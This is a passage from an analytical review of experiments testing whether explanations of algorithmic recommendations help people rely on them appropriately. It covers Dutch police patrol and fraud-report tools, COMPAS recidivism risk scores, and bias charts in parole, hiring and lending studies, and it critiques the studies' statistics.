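Mehrotra and colleagues also report two effect sizes for their main result, on measures of appropriate trust, that cannot both be right. They give a partial eta squared below 0.01 and a Cohen's d of 0.65. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. With two equal groups, a d of 0.65 corresponds to a partial eta squared of about 0.10. With four groups, partial eta squared would be about 0.05 even if only the two extremes were that far apart.

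The null result probably holds despite these errors. A true difference of 0.65 between two conditions would have been fairly easy to detect with 45 people in each, so the smaller figure is more believable. If the researchers also treated rounds as independent in this test, that would have made a false positive more likely, yet they still found no significant difference. The evidence that people found explanations useful is much weaker.

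### Following the tool because checking is too much work

Twelve lay participants said that when an explanation was hard to follow, they accepted the tool's answer because checking it took too much effort. One had read that the army controlled the region around the town of Assen, could not see how a police officer was supposed to judge that, and accepted the AI's answer.

These participants were describing automation bias, and here the explanation made checking more work. Only twelve people (7% of the group) reported doing this, though others may have done so without mentioning it. Their remarks fit the lay people's more general comments. Because the task was new to them, some thought the system must know what it was doing, while 23% doubted its effectiveness whether or not they had seen explanations.

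The regression results suggest a general tendency to accept the tool's recommendations. The strongest predictor of whether a lay person relied on the tool appropriately in a given round was whether the tool was right. People who usually accept recommendations would produce this pattern, because accepting a recommendation is appropriate only when the tool is right.

### Citizens reporting online fraud

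The citizen experiments used a mock version of software that the Dutch police have offered the public since September 2019. *Smart Choice Guide to Online Trading Fraud*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, describes the real tool, which helps people who want to report that an online seller or buyer has cheated them. The tool extracts basic facts from the person's description of what happened, such as whether they paid, and asks the person to confirm them. It then applies legal rules to assess whether there could be fraud, and advises the person either to continue with the report or to do something else, such as contact a legal help desk. People can ignore the advice, and the police process every report they receive.

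The tool is partly meant to discourage unfounded reports. When it launched, Security Management's *Hulp bij onlineaangifte internetoplichting* quoted an official at the national fraud desk who said that about 10,000 of the 42,000 reports made each year turned out not to describe a crime.

*Trust in algorithmic recommendations* (Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues, 2021) is an early summary of both experiments. Participants tried to file a fraud report, received a recommendation and an explanation, and then decided whether to file. The first experiment, with 717 people, compared a procedural explanation of how the algorithm reaches its advice, a rationale for the particular recommendation, and the two combined. The second, with 1,005 people, tested the effect of also telling people what they could do instead.

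The full article, *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, appeared online in December 2024 and in the journal in 2025. It reports that each of the three explanations increased trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. According to the early summary, the increase in trust was major and varied little between the types of explanation, and suggesting an alternative had an added effect that was "limited but real". The researchers suggest that citizens may respond to the effort of explaining, whatever the explanation contains.

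One account of the first experiment only partly supports that suggestion. In Utrecht University's *Increasing trust in the police*, Nieuwenhuizen said that reasons for the specific decision affected trust substantially, while procedural information had only a small effect. If so, some explanation was better than none, but its content also mattered.

### Advice that never varied

Every participant saw the same recommendation, and the researchers did not include a deliberately wrong one for comparison. The experiments therefore cannot show whether explanations made citizens better at rejecting bad advice or more compliant. They also cannot show over-trust, because a rise in trust could equally be a correction if people had trusted the tool too little before.

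Utrecht University reports that 72% of the people whom the live tool advised not to file a report filed one anyway. In the experiment, only 9.4% of those given a rationale for this advice did. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first group believed that a fraudster had taken their money, while the second was taking part in a survey. The live tool also gave explanations of some kind already. Because of the experiment, the police had Nieuwenhuizen rewrite all the tool's messages advising against a report.

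Suppose the tool advises 100 people not to file and is wrong about 10 of them, who are real victims. Suppose also that people ignore right and wrong advice equally often. The two rates would then give these results:

| | 72% ignore the advice | 9.4% ignore the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Unfounded reports filed (of 90) | 65 | 8 |
| Real victims who give up (of 10) | 3 | 9 |

The police avoid processing 57 unfounded reports, but six more victims go without an investigation. Under-reliance falls from 72% to about 9%, and over-reliance rises from 28% to about 91%. The police would notice only the reduced workload. Because they process every report they receive, a victim who ignores bad advice is still protected, but one who follows it files no report for anyone to review.

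Real people might not ignore right and wrong advice equally often, and the content of the explanation could affect this. Utrecht University gives two examples of the new reasons: the police system lists the web shop as trustworthy, or the person has not waited long enough before reporting. A victim knows when she paid, so she can catch a mistake about the waiting period, but she cannot check a police list of trustworthy shops. Researchers could plant an error in each kind of reason and test whether people notice the one about the waiting period but miss the one about the shop.

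There is reason to expect at least some harm from persuasion. Selten and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by van der Waa and colleagues in which explanations persuaded users to follow incorrect recommendations. If citizens respond to the mere effort of explaining, explanations will strengthen wrong advice as much as right advice.

### Why citizens moved and officers did not

| Participants | Advice known to be wrong | Effect of explanations on trust | Effect on following advice |
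|---|---|---|---|
| 124 serving officers, escape routes | None | None detected | None detected |
| 12 retired officers, patrols | 4 rounds in 8 | Higher with text and pictures, but too few people to tell | No clear effect |
| 180 lay people, patrols | 4 rounds in 8 | None detected | None detected |
| 717 citizens, fraud reports (first experiment) | None | Increase | Increase |

Explanations did not change trust among the professionals or the 180 lay people, who had no police experience, so a lack of police experience alone cannot explain why the citizens responded differently. Sample size explains part of the difference, because the citizen experiments could detect smaller effects than the others could. But an effect as large as the citizens' should have shown up among the lay people, and probably among the serving officers too.

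A better explanation is that the citizens had no knowledge or evidence of their own to compare with the tool's advice. Few people know what the law counts as fraud, so the citizens learned something new from a reason for the advice. The serving officers already knew the reasons they were given. In at least five of the eight rounds of the patrol experiment, the lay people had notes that pointed to a different hotspot from the tool's, so they had contrary evidence to weigh against any explanation.

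The patrol explanations were also harder to take in. They presented percentages, an earlier case and a weather forecast within a three-minute limit, whereas citizens got a short reason. A missing explanation probably also means something different in the two settings. A person who believes she is a victim of fraud may well feel brushed off if the police website turns her away without a reason, whereas an unexplained hotspot on a map gives little cause for offence. Testerink, Nieuwenhuizen and Bex (2023), in *Wat doet het ertoe dat je een mens bent?*, describe the result for citizens as a large fall in trust when the explanation is missing.

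The experiments differed in all these respects at once, so none of them directly tested any of these accounts. The effect on citizens may also not extend to other decisions. *Explaining why the computer says no* (2023), on citizens' trust in government algorithms, found that explanations raised trust more than access to the algorithm did, but the effects of transparency were not robust across the kinds of decision it tested. Nieuwenhuizen's doctoral thesis similarly concluded that no single form of transparency serves every audience, according to Utrecht University's *Algorithmic transparency in government*.

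## Lay people predicting reoffending with explained risk scores

In experiments on reoffending, researchers show online workers profiles from old court cases, often with a risk score. They can compare the workers' predictions with what each defendant went on to do, whereas researchers in the Dutch patrol experiment had to invent the right answer. They have found little sign that explaining the score makes predictions more accurate, although people often rate the explanations as useful. One likely reason is that many of the tool's errors cannot be detected from the profile, so no explanation of the score could reveal them.

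### The task

Many of the experiments use data from COMPAS, a commercial tool that many US courts use to score defendants. The news organisation ProPublica released COMPAS scores and court records with its 2016 investigation of the tool. The version used in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) covers 7,214 defendants. Each profile gives the defendant's age, sex and race, the number of earlier crimes, juvenile felonies and juvenile misdemeanours, and the seriousness of the current charge. Participants predict whether the defendant will reoffend within two years. The company behind COMPAS publishes little about how it works, and experimenters often train their own simple model on the same records and explain that model's predictions.

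Predicting reoffending is a popular task in experiments because the outcomes are known, so researchers can mark every prediction right or wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), a review of explanation experiments, lists three from 2021 alone that used this task.

The task is very different from a judge's decision. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, points out that participants see a few relevant facts in the same format every time, whereas judges also see police reports, victim statements and clinical assessments. Some of this material is informative, such as signs of remorse, and some is noise, such as the defendant's demeanour. The online workers' answers also don't send anyone to jail, and the workers only predict reoffending, whereas a judge has to decide whether to release the defendant. Two judges who agree that a man has a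 60% chance of rearrest can disagree about releasing him, because one of them considers a wrongful detention worse than a further crime.

The outcomes are also imperfect measures of reoffending. Researchers can observe only people whom a judge released, so pretrial records leave out the defendants who worried judges most. The records usually count arrests or convictions rather than crimes. If a man reoffends and the police never catch him, researchers count his "high" score as an error and anyone who accepted it as over-reliant.

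### Predicting without a score

The best-known baseline comes from Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, who found in 2018 that lay people predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS did. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think the design probably inflated the participants' accuracy, because they learned immediately after each prediction whether it was right. Judges get no such feedback, and experiments without it found considerably poorer human accuracy.

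Liu and colleagues had one group of participants predict reoffending without any help. For COMPAS defendants aged 26 or over, these participants were right 60.0% of the time, compared with 65.5% for the researchers' model. Half of the defendants in the sample had reoffended, so random guessing would have scored 50%. Lay people can therefore predict reoffending somewhat better than chance, and the model is only a little more accurate than they are.

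### What one explanation can tell a reader

The following profile is invented, but its format follows Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023), in *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?*:

| | |
|---|---|
| Age and sex | 23, male |
| Prior convictions | 4 |
| Juvenile record | No felonies, 1 misdemeanour |
| Current charge | Drug possession (felony) |
| Risk score | 7 out of 10 |
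| Raised the score, most important first | Prior convictions, age, juvenile misdemeanour, felony charge |
| Lowered the score, most important first | No juvenile felonies, type of offence |

This feature-based explanation may remind readers of facts they overlooked. One participant in Ibrahim and colleagues' study kept forgetting to consider age until it appeared in the explanations.

However, she cannot use it to find a wrong input, because the profile and the score come from the same record. If a clerk entered four convictions instead of one, the profile will show four and the score will be based on four. She has no second source to check against, unlike the custody sergeant in the earlier example, who could compare the tool's five arrests with the three in his file.

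She might instead find a weight that looks wrong, though it may be correct. In a pilot study by Liu and colleagues, the model treated a violent charge as a sign that a defendant would keep to the terms of his release, and a participant thought it should count as a sign that he wouldn't. The researchers suggest that people facing serious charges may behave more carefully because they have more to lose. If so, someone who overrules the model for this reason is rejecting good advice.

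A counterfactual explanation has the same limits. A reader who learns that the tool would have rated the man low risk with one conviction instead of four learns nothing new about him. If the tool lacks a decisive fact, such as that he completed drug treatment, the profile lacks it too.

### Explained scores against bare scores

Ben Green and Yiling Chen (2019) compared several ways of presenting an algorithm's prediction, in one experiment on defendants and another on loans. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, people who saw the algorithm's risk assessment predicted reoffending more accurately than those who did not, but less accurately than the algorithm. Ibrahim and colleagues report that neither an explanation nor feedback improved participants' performance.

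Ibrahim and colleagues then used Green and Chen's method to test newer explanations. 559 US online workers each rated 30 defendants from 0 to 10 on how likely they were to commit another crime before trial. One group saw only the defendants' profiles, and another also saw a risk score without an explanation. Two groups got feature-based explanations, with one group seeing all the inputs that raised or lowered the score and the other seeing only the most important input in each direction. The last two groups got three counterfactuals for each defendant. In one group these could change any input, and in the other only age, prior convictions and the degree of the charge.

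The researchers treated each rating as a probability f, so that 7 out of 10 became 0.7, and compared it with the outcome o, which was 1 if the person reoffended and 0 if not:

score = 1 − (f − o)².

The model averaged 0.80. People who saw only profiles averaged about 0.71, as calculated from the published figures. The table shows how much each kind of advice narrowed that gap.

| | Average score | Share of the gap closed |
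|---|---|---|
| Bare score | 0.76 | 56% |
| All inputs listed | 0.76 | 54% |
| Most important inputs only | 0.75 | 47% |
| Counterfactuals, any input | 0.75 | 45% |
| Counterfactuals, three inputs | 0.74 | 38% |

Every group with advice did better than the group without it, but none of the explanations significantly improved on showing the score alone. The averages were also low. A participant who rated every defendant 5 without reading anything would have scored exactly 0.75. The unaided group did worse than that because the formula gives very low scores to confident mistakes. For example, a rating of 9 for someone who does not reoffend scores only 0.19. Seeing the model's score may have helped partly by drawing people away from extreme ratings.

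Ibrahim and colleagues also looked separately at the cases in which the model's score was wrong. Only the group shown counterfactuals that could change any input did significantly better in these cases than the group shown the score alone (p < .05). This is weak evidence that people spotted errors, because with four explanations to test, the chance that at least one would pass the 5% threshold by luck is about 19% if the tests are independent.

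People can also do better on the cases the model gets wrong without recognising its errors. Suppose the model rates a group of men 8 and exactly 80% of them reoffend. A participant who copies the 8 scores 0.36 on each man who does not reoffend, while one who always lowers it to 6 scores 0.64. The second participant looks better at catching errors but averages 0.80 over the whole group, compared with 0.84 for the first. The counterfactual group's results fit this pattern, since it improved on the wrong cases but closed less of the overall gap than the group shown only the score. A general habit of discounting the model would explain both results, and that habit also leads to under-reliance.

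Participants rated most of the explanations as moderately useful, at about 3.2 out of 5. They rated the counterfactuals limited to three inputs lower, at 2.85. Participants who found their explanations more useful did not predict better. One participant objected that the counterfactuals showed "how the algorithm could have decided differently but not why". Another gave up on them because they involved extreme ages or unrelated crimes. The software had generated them at random, so counterfactuals closer to the defendant might have worked better.

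Lay people can also pay too little attention to a score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2019 experiment by Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing algorithmic advice. That figure includes cases where participants already agreed with the advice. If they had first disagreed in a third of all cases, they would have switched in about a fifth of those disagreements. As with the Dutch officers, the figure does not show whether resisting the advice was a mistake.

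The 2026 review adds more criticism of these designs than new experiments on explanations, and the laboratory studies of lay people it discusses date from 2018 to 2020. Most risk instruments in use still rely on older statistical formulas, so the tools have changed little, but attitudes may have changed more. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, participants lowered the model's scores more for black defendants than for white ones, and one explained that they expected the algorithm to be racist.

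### A familiar subject and an unfamiliar one

Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, asked whether explanations work better on subjects that people know about. They had 782 participants predict whether defendants would reoffend within two years, and 561 predict whether spruce or fir was the main kind of tree in an area. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said that they knew more about reoffending. Everyone worked through 32 cases, giving a prediction, seeing the model's, and then making a final choice. A control group saw the model's prediction alone. The other four groups also saw one of the following:

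- how important each input was;
- how much each input contributed to the prediction;
- the most similar earlier cases;
- a counterfactual.

Wang and Yin tested whether the explanations helped people understand the model, recognise when it was uncertain, and trust it to the right degree. Their extended version, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, reports three experiments. Many of the explanations met none of these aims when the subject was unfamiliar. The list of contributions met more of them than the other explanations did when people were familiar with the subject, even if the model was complex.

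This is the most encouraging result for explained risk scores, but it concerns people's understanding of the model and trust in it as well as whether they catch its errors. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) cites Wang and Yin's experiment among those suggesting that explanations can increase over-reliance. Both readings can be right, because one explanation can help while another misleads, and people who understand a model better can still accept more of its mistakes.

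The familiarity was also only self-reported. Far more people have opinions about crime than about spruce, but Liu and colleagues' unaided participants were only 10 percentage points more accurate than a coin flip at predicting reoffending. A list of feature contributions may be easier to follow when it matches what readers already believe, whether or not it helps them see that the model is wrong.

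### Letting people question the model

Liu and colleagues suspected that explanations fail because people can't interact with them, so they built interactive ones. Their basic version coloured each fact in the profile to show whether it raised or lowered the prediction. The interactive version let people change the facts, for instance by dragging a slider to make the defendant older, and see whether the prediction changed.

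They tested both versions on COMPAS cases and on US Department of Justice records, where the task was to predict whether a released defendant would be rearrested before trial or miss a court date. For each set of records, they assigned 1,296 online workers to six groups of 216. One group had no help, two had explanations only during practice, and three also saw explained predictions in the 20 test cases. No group saw predictions without explanations, so the experiment can compare one explanation with another but cannot isolate the effect of adding an explanation.

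Accuracy did not differ significantly among the six groups in either set of records, even between people who saw the model's predictions and those who had no help. The sample was large enough that the study was unlikely to miss a sizeable effect. Ibrahim and colleagues found a benefit from seeing a score, but their measure rewarded people for moderating an extreme rating, which Liu and colleagues' yes-or-no measure did not.

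Over-reliance generally rose. People who saw explained predictions agreed with wrong ones more often than people predicting without help made the same errors. Over-reliance was no lower with interactive explanations than with coloured ones, and in the pretrial records it was highest in the group that had interactive explanations throughout. If accuracy stayed level while over-reliance rose, people must also have accepted more correct predictions, which is what would happen if they were being persuaded.

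Participants nevertheless found the help in the scored cases more useful when it was fully interactive than when it was static throughout. Those with fully interactive help also spent longer on the task, a median of 12 minutes against 7 for the other groups. Participants who had used interactive explanations were more likely to name age and type of offence as the facts that influenced them most in the pretrial task, and race and sex in the COMPAS task. Liu and colleagues worry that the sliders reinforced existing prejudices, though they call this finding preliminary.

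The experiment also included errors that people had a better chance of noticing. The researchers trained each model only on older defendants, then tested it on younger ones as well. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

| | Unaided people | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrial records, aged 25 or over | 60.9% | 68.4% |
| Pretrial records, under 25 | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| COMPAS, aged 26 or over | 60.0% | 65.5% |
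| COMPAS, under 26 | 54.5% | 56.1% |

The model lost most of its advantage on younger defendants, but the researchers made this drop somewhat larger by choosing the random sample, out of five, that showed the greatest drop. In the pretrial records, every group agreed with fewer of the model's wrong predictions for younger defendants than for older ones. Some groups showed the same tendency in the COMPAS results.

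For younger defendants, people's answers also tended to match the model's right predictions more often than its wrong ones. The difference was significant in five of the six comparisons where people did not see the predictions, but in only two of the six where they did. Counting significant results is a crude test, but it suggests that people had some ability to tell where the model was wrong, and lost part of it once they saw the model's answer. Liu and colleagues propose telling users how closely each case resembles the training data, which would warn them about unreliable predictions in a way that a list of coloured facts does not.

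### Errors that nobody could have seen

Suppose 100 men have identical profiles, including age, convictions and charge, and a tool correctly gives each of them a 70% risk of rearrest, with the same explanation. It predicts rearrest for all of them, but only 70 are rearrested. A reader who sees only the profiles, scores and explanations cannot tell which 30 predictions are wrong.

If she rejects the prediction for a share q of the men, she will on average catch 30q errors and throw away 70q right predictions. The number of correct decisions is then

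70(1 − q) + 30q = 70 − 40q.

She does best by accepting every output (q = 0). Her over-reliance is then 100%, and reducing it would make her results worse. For any q, her over-reliance is 1 − q and her under-reliance is q, so the two add up to 100%. A lower total would show that she can tell right outputs from wrong ones.

Liu and colleagues' participants showed no ability to tell right predictions from wrong ones when the defendants were older. In both sets of records, they tended to agree with wrong predictions at least as often as with right ones, so their rates of over-reliance (agreeing with wrong predictions) and under-reliance (rejecting right ones) added up to roughly 100% or more. This would be expected if the profiles contained little to show which predictions were wrong.

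Other evidence suggests that these profiles contain little information that the tools don't already use. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools that scored how well each one ranks people by risk. The scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.73, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Modern machine learning should do better if the usual inputs contain complicated patterns that older formulas miss, but comparisons have given mixed results. This does not prove that reoffending is random. Someone with other facts about the defendant might predict it better, as some judges appear to, but the lay participants had no other facts.

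The argument also supports Guo and colleagues' view that accepting a wrong output can be reasonable, since a participant who accepts all 30 wrong predictions has made the best use of her information. They would first ask how much a perfectly rational person could gain by combining her own judgement with the tool's. If her judgement rests on the same few facts and adds nothing to them, she gains nothing, and no explanation can make her more accurate than the tool.

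This limit applies only to errors that come from chance or from facts that neither the model nor the reader has. A reader may be able to correct for a miscounted conviction if she has the correct file, or for a model trained without data on young defendants if someone tells her about the gap. An explanation could also help a judge by making the uncertainty clear. It cannot identify which 30 of 100 men with a 70% risk will not reoffend, but a judge who understands that there are 30 of them may decide that the risk does not justify holding all 100.

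## Explanations meant to show that a tool is biased

Explanations of a risk score rarely show which individual scores are wrong, but they could describe how the tool's errors differ between groups, so that a judge or parole board can allow for the difference. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tested this on lay people deciding parole cases and reported fairer decisions. Chance alone could produce that improvement, because participants made four times as many decisions with the explanation as unaided. Two experiments on hiring and lending give better evidence about when people notice a tool's bias and what they do about it.

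### The bias chart

The explanation was a chart about the AI's recommendations to deny parole. Its measure of bias was the gap between racial groups in positive predictive value, which is the share of these recommendations that are right because the candidate does go on to reoffend. If the share is 70% for white candidates and 50% for black candidates, the gap is 20 points. A red line marked the size and direction of the gap, and bars showed how much each input contributed to it. To calculate a bar, a developer shuffles one input among the candidates and measures the gap again:

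contribution of an input = original gap − average gap after shuffling that input.

If shuffling prior convictions cuts the gap from 20 points to 8, prior convictions contribute 12 points.

A parole board that knew of such a gap would have reason to give less weight to a "deny" recommendation when the candidate is black, and to read the file more closely.

In the experiment, however, both the advice and the charts were simulated. Daish and colleagues made the advice right exactly half the time for every combination of race, sex and outcome, and generated the charts' figures at random. Half the charts showed a large bias and half a small one, but the advice had none. Participants who corrected for the bias in the chart would have treated the groups differently for no reason.

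### Parole decisions with and without the chart

The participants were 48 online workers in the United States, with 12 each of black men, black women, white men and white women. They granted or denied parole to candidates whose profiles came from the COMPAS records. Daish and colleagues assigned each criminal history to candidates of both races and sexes, so that neither race nor sex predicted reoffending, and added a photograph to each profile. Half of the candidates had reoffended. Each participant worked under all three conditions, in an order that varied between participants.

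| | Unaided | AI advice | AI advice and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Agreement with the AI | – | 58.9% | 56.6% |
| Usability score (out of 100) | 75.8 | 72.8 | 65.2 |

Daish and colleagues measured automation bias as agreement with the AI. The chart did not significantly reduce agreement (p = .305), though the data are consistent with anything from a 7-point fall to a 2-point rise.

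Because the AI was right exactly half the time, as in the Dutch patrol experiment, over-reliance and under-reliance can again be calculated from agreement and accuracy. Over-reliance was about 49% without the chart and 47% with it, while under-reliance was 32% without it and 34% with it. The same people made the wrong decision in 40% of cases when they worked unaided, so wrong advice raised their error rate by about 10 points and right advice lowered it by about 8. The chart may have slightly weakened the influence of both right and wrong advice, as a general warning might, but the differences are too small to establish this.

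Participants also found the chart hard to use, with a significant drop in usability even though they had watched a video explaining it. They correctly identified how much bias a chart showed 65% of the time and which group it disadvantaged 60% of the time. Daish and colleagues consider this a high degree of understanding and conclude that participants deliberately moderated the AI's bias. But a person who misidentifies the disadvantaged group 40% of the time will often correct in the wrong direction.

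### Why the gaps between groups shrank

The claim of fairer decisions is based on how differently each participant treated the groups. For accuracy, Daish and colleagues calculated the absolute difference between each participant's percentage of correct decisions about men and about women. They did the same for black and white candidates, then averaged the differences over all 48 participants.

This average is above zero even if nobody is biased. An unaided participant judged only four men and four women. If she was right about three of the men and two of the women, her gap was 25 points, but luck could easily produce that. As she makes more decisions, luck evens out and the gap shrinks. For a person with accuracy a who treats both groups alike and judges n people from each, the average gap is roughly

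0.8 × √(2a(1 − a) ÷ n).

With a = 0.6 and n = 4, 8 and 16, exact calculation gives average gaps of about 27, 19 and 14 points. The reported gaps are very similar:

| Average accuracy gap, in points | Unaided | AI advice | AI advice and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between sexes | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Between races | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Expected from chance alone | 27 | 19 | 14 |

The reported gaps are a little smaller than would be expected by chance. The balanced design may explain this, since someone who denied parole to everyone would be right about exactly half of each group and have no gap.

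The other measures have the same problem, and some rest on even fewer cases. The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders to whom a participant denies parole. Unaided participants saw two non-reoffenders of each race, so each participant's gap between races could only be 0, 50 or 100 percentage points. If participants decided each of these cases by coin flip, the average gap would be 37.5 points. The reported gap was 39.6 points between races and 29.2 between sexes.

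Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, had already described this problem for people who audit models. They proved that common measures of the gaps between groups are too large on average, because random variation within each group adds to the apparent difference. In their simulations, the exaggeration grew as the groups got smaller, and it appeared even when all groups were equal. When they tested a model that predicts income, the usual method indicated clear differences between racial groups and between age groups in how many high earners the model found, but after correction the data were consistent with no difference.

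Daish and colleagues chose unsigned gaps because signed gaps can cancel out when one participant favours men and another favours women, which hides both biases. Unsigned gaps avoid this, but they also stop chance differences in opposite directions from cancelling out.

The researchers anticipated an objection to the unequal numbers of decisions. Before the experiment, they ran a simulation with synthetic data and found that the variability introduced by the design was not significant. They do not report the size of the simulated effect, and their finding is hard to reconcile with the arithmetic. For 48 unbiased people who are right 60% of the time, the expected fall from 27 to 14 points is more than three and a half times its standard error, so a statistical test would usually find it significant. Varying the order of the conditions does not solve the problem, because the condition with the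 chart always had 32 decisions.

Two other results suggest that the gaps narrowed by chance. The gap between sexes fell about as much as the gap between races, although the charts concerned only race. The gaps had also already fallen when participants saw advice without a chart. The chart may still have had some effect, but detecting it would require comparing equal numbers of decisions. Because the 32 decisions included every combination of race, sex and outcome four times, the researchers could draw balanced sets of eight from them and compare those with the unaided decisions.

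### An average that does not fit

Daish and colleagues also report that the chart made participants' own denials of parole more accurate. The positive predictive value of those denials was 45% unaided, 53% with AI advice and 63% with the chart. Two of these figures are difficult to square with an accuracy near 60%. When half the candidates reoffend,

positive predictive value = ½ + (accuracy − ½) ÷ (2 × share denied parole).

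With 60% accuracy, this is always above 50%. It is 60% if people deny parole to half the candidates, and it cannot fall below about 56%.

The 45% after eight decisions is probably low because the researchers averaged each person's percentage instead of pooling the decisions. Someone who denies parole to one candidate out of eight gets either 0% or 100%, and someone who denies nobody has no percentage. If the researchers counted people who denied nobody as 0%, the average would be too low after eight decisions and would rise as people made more decisions. The 63% after 32 decisions is about what 60% accuracy implies. The rise from 45% is therefore poor evidence that people became better at recognising who would reoffend, especially as their overall accuracy did not change.

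### Biased hiring advice with a plausible reason

*When Bias Backfires* (Kuhl and Bush, 2025) tested a biased AI whose explanations did not reveal the bias, whereas the charts in the parole experiment showed a bias that did not exist. Participants played hiring managers choosing one candidate from each pair, based on a photograph and scores for experience, references, soft skills and education. They made 20 choices alone, 20 with the AI's recommendations and 20 more alone. When a man and a woman competed, the AI always recommended the man to some participants and always recommended the woman to others. Half the participants also saw a counterfactual explanation, such as "If candidate B's Education had been higher, I would have recommended candidate B."

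That explanation was false. The rule behind the recommendations ignored scores when a man competed with a woman, so a better education would not have changed the recommendation. For the explanation, the researchers picked a score on which the rejected candidate was weaker.

Only eight of the 294 people in the main analysis reported noticing any systematic bias. When the candidates were similarly qualified, participants followed the AI about 70% of the time, and explanations did not significantly change this rate (p = .123) or trust (p = .382). A single recommendation of a man over a similar woman is unremarkable, because the bias lay in the pattern across many pairs. Each explanation gave the participant a separate, plausible reason for one pair.

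In the final 20 choices, made without the AI, people who had seen unexplained recommendations moved towards the sex the AI had favoured, while those who had seen explanations moved towards the other sex. Kuhl and Bush had predicted a shift towards the AI's bias. They suggest that the explanations provoked resistance, perhaps without people being aware of it, and warn that the reversal may only replace one bias with another.

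The difference between the two patterns was significant (p = .003), and the comparison does not have the parole experiment's flaw, because Kuhl and Bush kept the sign of each shift and gave every group the same number of choices. But the result is based on few decisions. They counted only pairs of candidates with equal total scores, and only 130 people had seen such a pair both before and after using the AI. More than half the participants had none in at least one of those phases, so most of the 130 probably had only one or two in each. The result should be repeated before anyone relies on explanations to keep people from absorbing a tool's bias. In an experiment on rental housing by Xinru Wang and colleagues, by contrast, explanations led to less fair decisions, and the effect continued after people lost access to the tool.

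### Loans, gender and women's colleges

*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people do better when the explanation accurately names the biased input. In the study, 350 people predicted whether applicants would repay a small loan on time. The researchers trained a model on real loan records to which they had added an artificial link between gender and repayment. For some participants, the model used gender itself, a protected feature. For others, it used the applicant's university, which was a proxy for gender because some of the universities were women's colleges. A proxy is an input that lets a model treat groups differently without receiving the protected feature.

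Participants judged ten applicants, learned about the model's bias, and judged ten more. In each set, the model predicted that three of the five men and two of the five women would repay on time. Some participants also saw a feature-based explanation, which showed a bar for each input, including gender or university.

When the bars showed gender, people noticed. They rated the model's fairness 0.89 points lower on a five-point scale than those without explanations did. When the bars showed university, the ratings did not change significantly. Yet in both cases explanations made the decisions less fair, because participants approved fewer women:

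| Change in the share of women approved | Model used gender | Model used university |
|---|---|---|
| Adding explanations | −13 points | −7 points |
| Later disclosing the bias to people with explanations | +8 points | +7 points |
| Later disclosing the bias and which colleges were women's colleges | – | +10 points |

The share of men approved did not change significantly in any of these comparisons. Some participants who saw the gender bar wrote that they tried to ignore gender, but others adopted the model's reasoning. The university bar misled people more subtly, by making a bias against women look like a fact about education. Without explanations, participants relied on their own views of a college, but with them, some justified a rejection by writing that the applicant "didn't go to a good college", when the only thing counted against the college was that it admitted women.

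Accuracy rose slightly with explanations, by 4 points for gender and 2 for university. This does not show better judgement, because Goyal and colleagues had built the link between gender and repayment into the outcomes they used for marking, so people who leaned towards the model's bias scored higher. Police records can distort measured accuracy in the same way. If officers search one group more often, they will find more of its offences, and a tool that rates its members as higher risk will look more accurate.

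The disclosures stated that the model approved women at only about 65% of the rate for men, below the 80% that counts as a warning sign under US anti-discrimination rules. Some participants also learned which colleges were women's colleges. People who had both of these facts and an explanation recognised the proxy bias and approved more women. However, people who received explanations and disclosures made decisions no fairer than those of people who received neither, because the disclosures only offset the harm the explanations had done.

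Goyal and colleagues conclude that disclosures work better alongside explanations, since approvals of women did not rise significantly without explanations. This conclusion is less certain than it seems, because approvals without explanations still rose by 6 points when the model used gender and by 3 or 8 points when it used university. Those rises are not far from the ones in the table, and the groups without explanations had fewer people. Everyone also received some disclosure between the two sets of applicants, so the study did not measure how much decisions would have changed with practice alone.

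### When an explanation reveals bias and when it hides it

An explanation can expose a bias if it truthfully names an input that the reader already considers illegitimate. A custody sergeant who saw "ethnicity: plus 10 points" would probably object. But few developers would give a risk tool ethnicity as an input, and an explanation showing "postcode: plus 10 points" would look like ordinary police knowledge. To recognise the bias, the sergeant would also need to know who lives in that postcode and how the tool's errors differ between groups, which an explanation of one man's score does not show.

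Noticing the bias also doesn't ensure that people correct it. Goyal and colleagues' participants recognised the gender bias and still approved fewer women. Those who wanted to correct it had to decide which women deserved a better prediction, but they saw applicants one at a time and couldn't view the whole pool. In an earlier experiment by Jakob Schoeffer and colleagues, which Goyal and colleagues cite, people who saw a protected feature in an explanation overrode the AI more often, even where overriding made the outcome less fair.

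A chart of group error rates avoids some of these difficulties, because it describes the pattern directly and does not depend on anyone recognising a proxy. It can still hide a bias through the choice of error rate. In this invented example, a tool advises on 100 parole candidates from each of two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates who would reoffend | 60 | 30 |
| Recommendations to deny parole | 60 | 20 |
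| Of these, candidates who would reoffend | 42 (70%) | 14 (70%) |
| Harmless candidates whom the tool would deny parole | 18 of 40 (45%) | 6 of 70 (9%) |

A chart of positive predictive value, the measure Daish and colleagues used, would show no bias here, since 70% of the "deny" recommendations are right in both groups. An equally accurate chart of false positive rates would show a gap of 36 points. A parole board that saw only the first chart would have no reason to suspect that a harmless candidate from group A was five times as likely as one from group B to get a "deny" recommendation.

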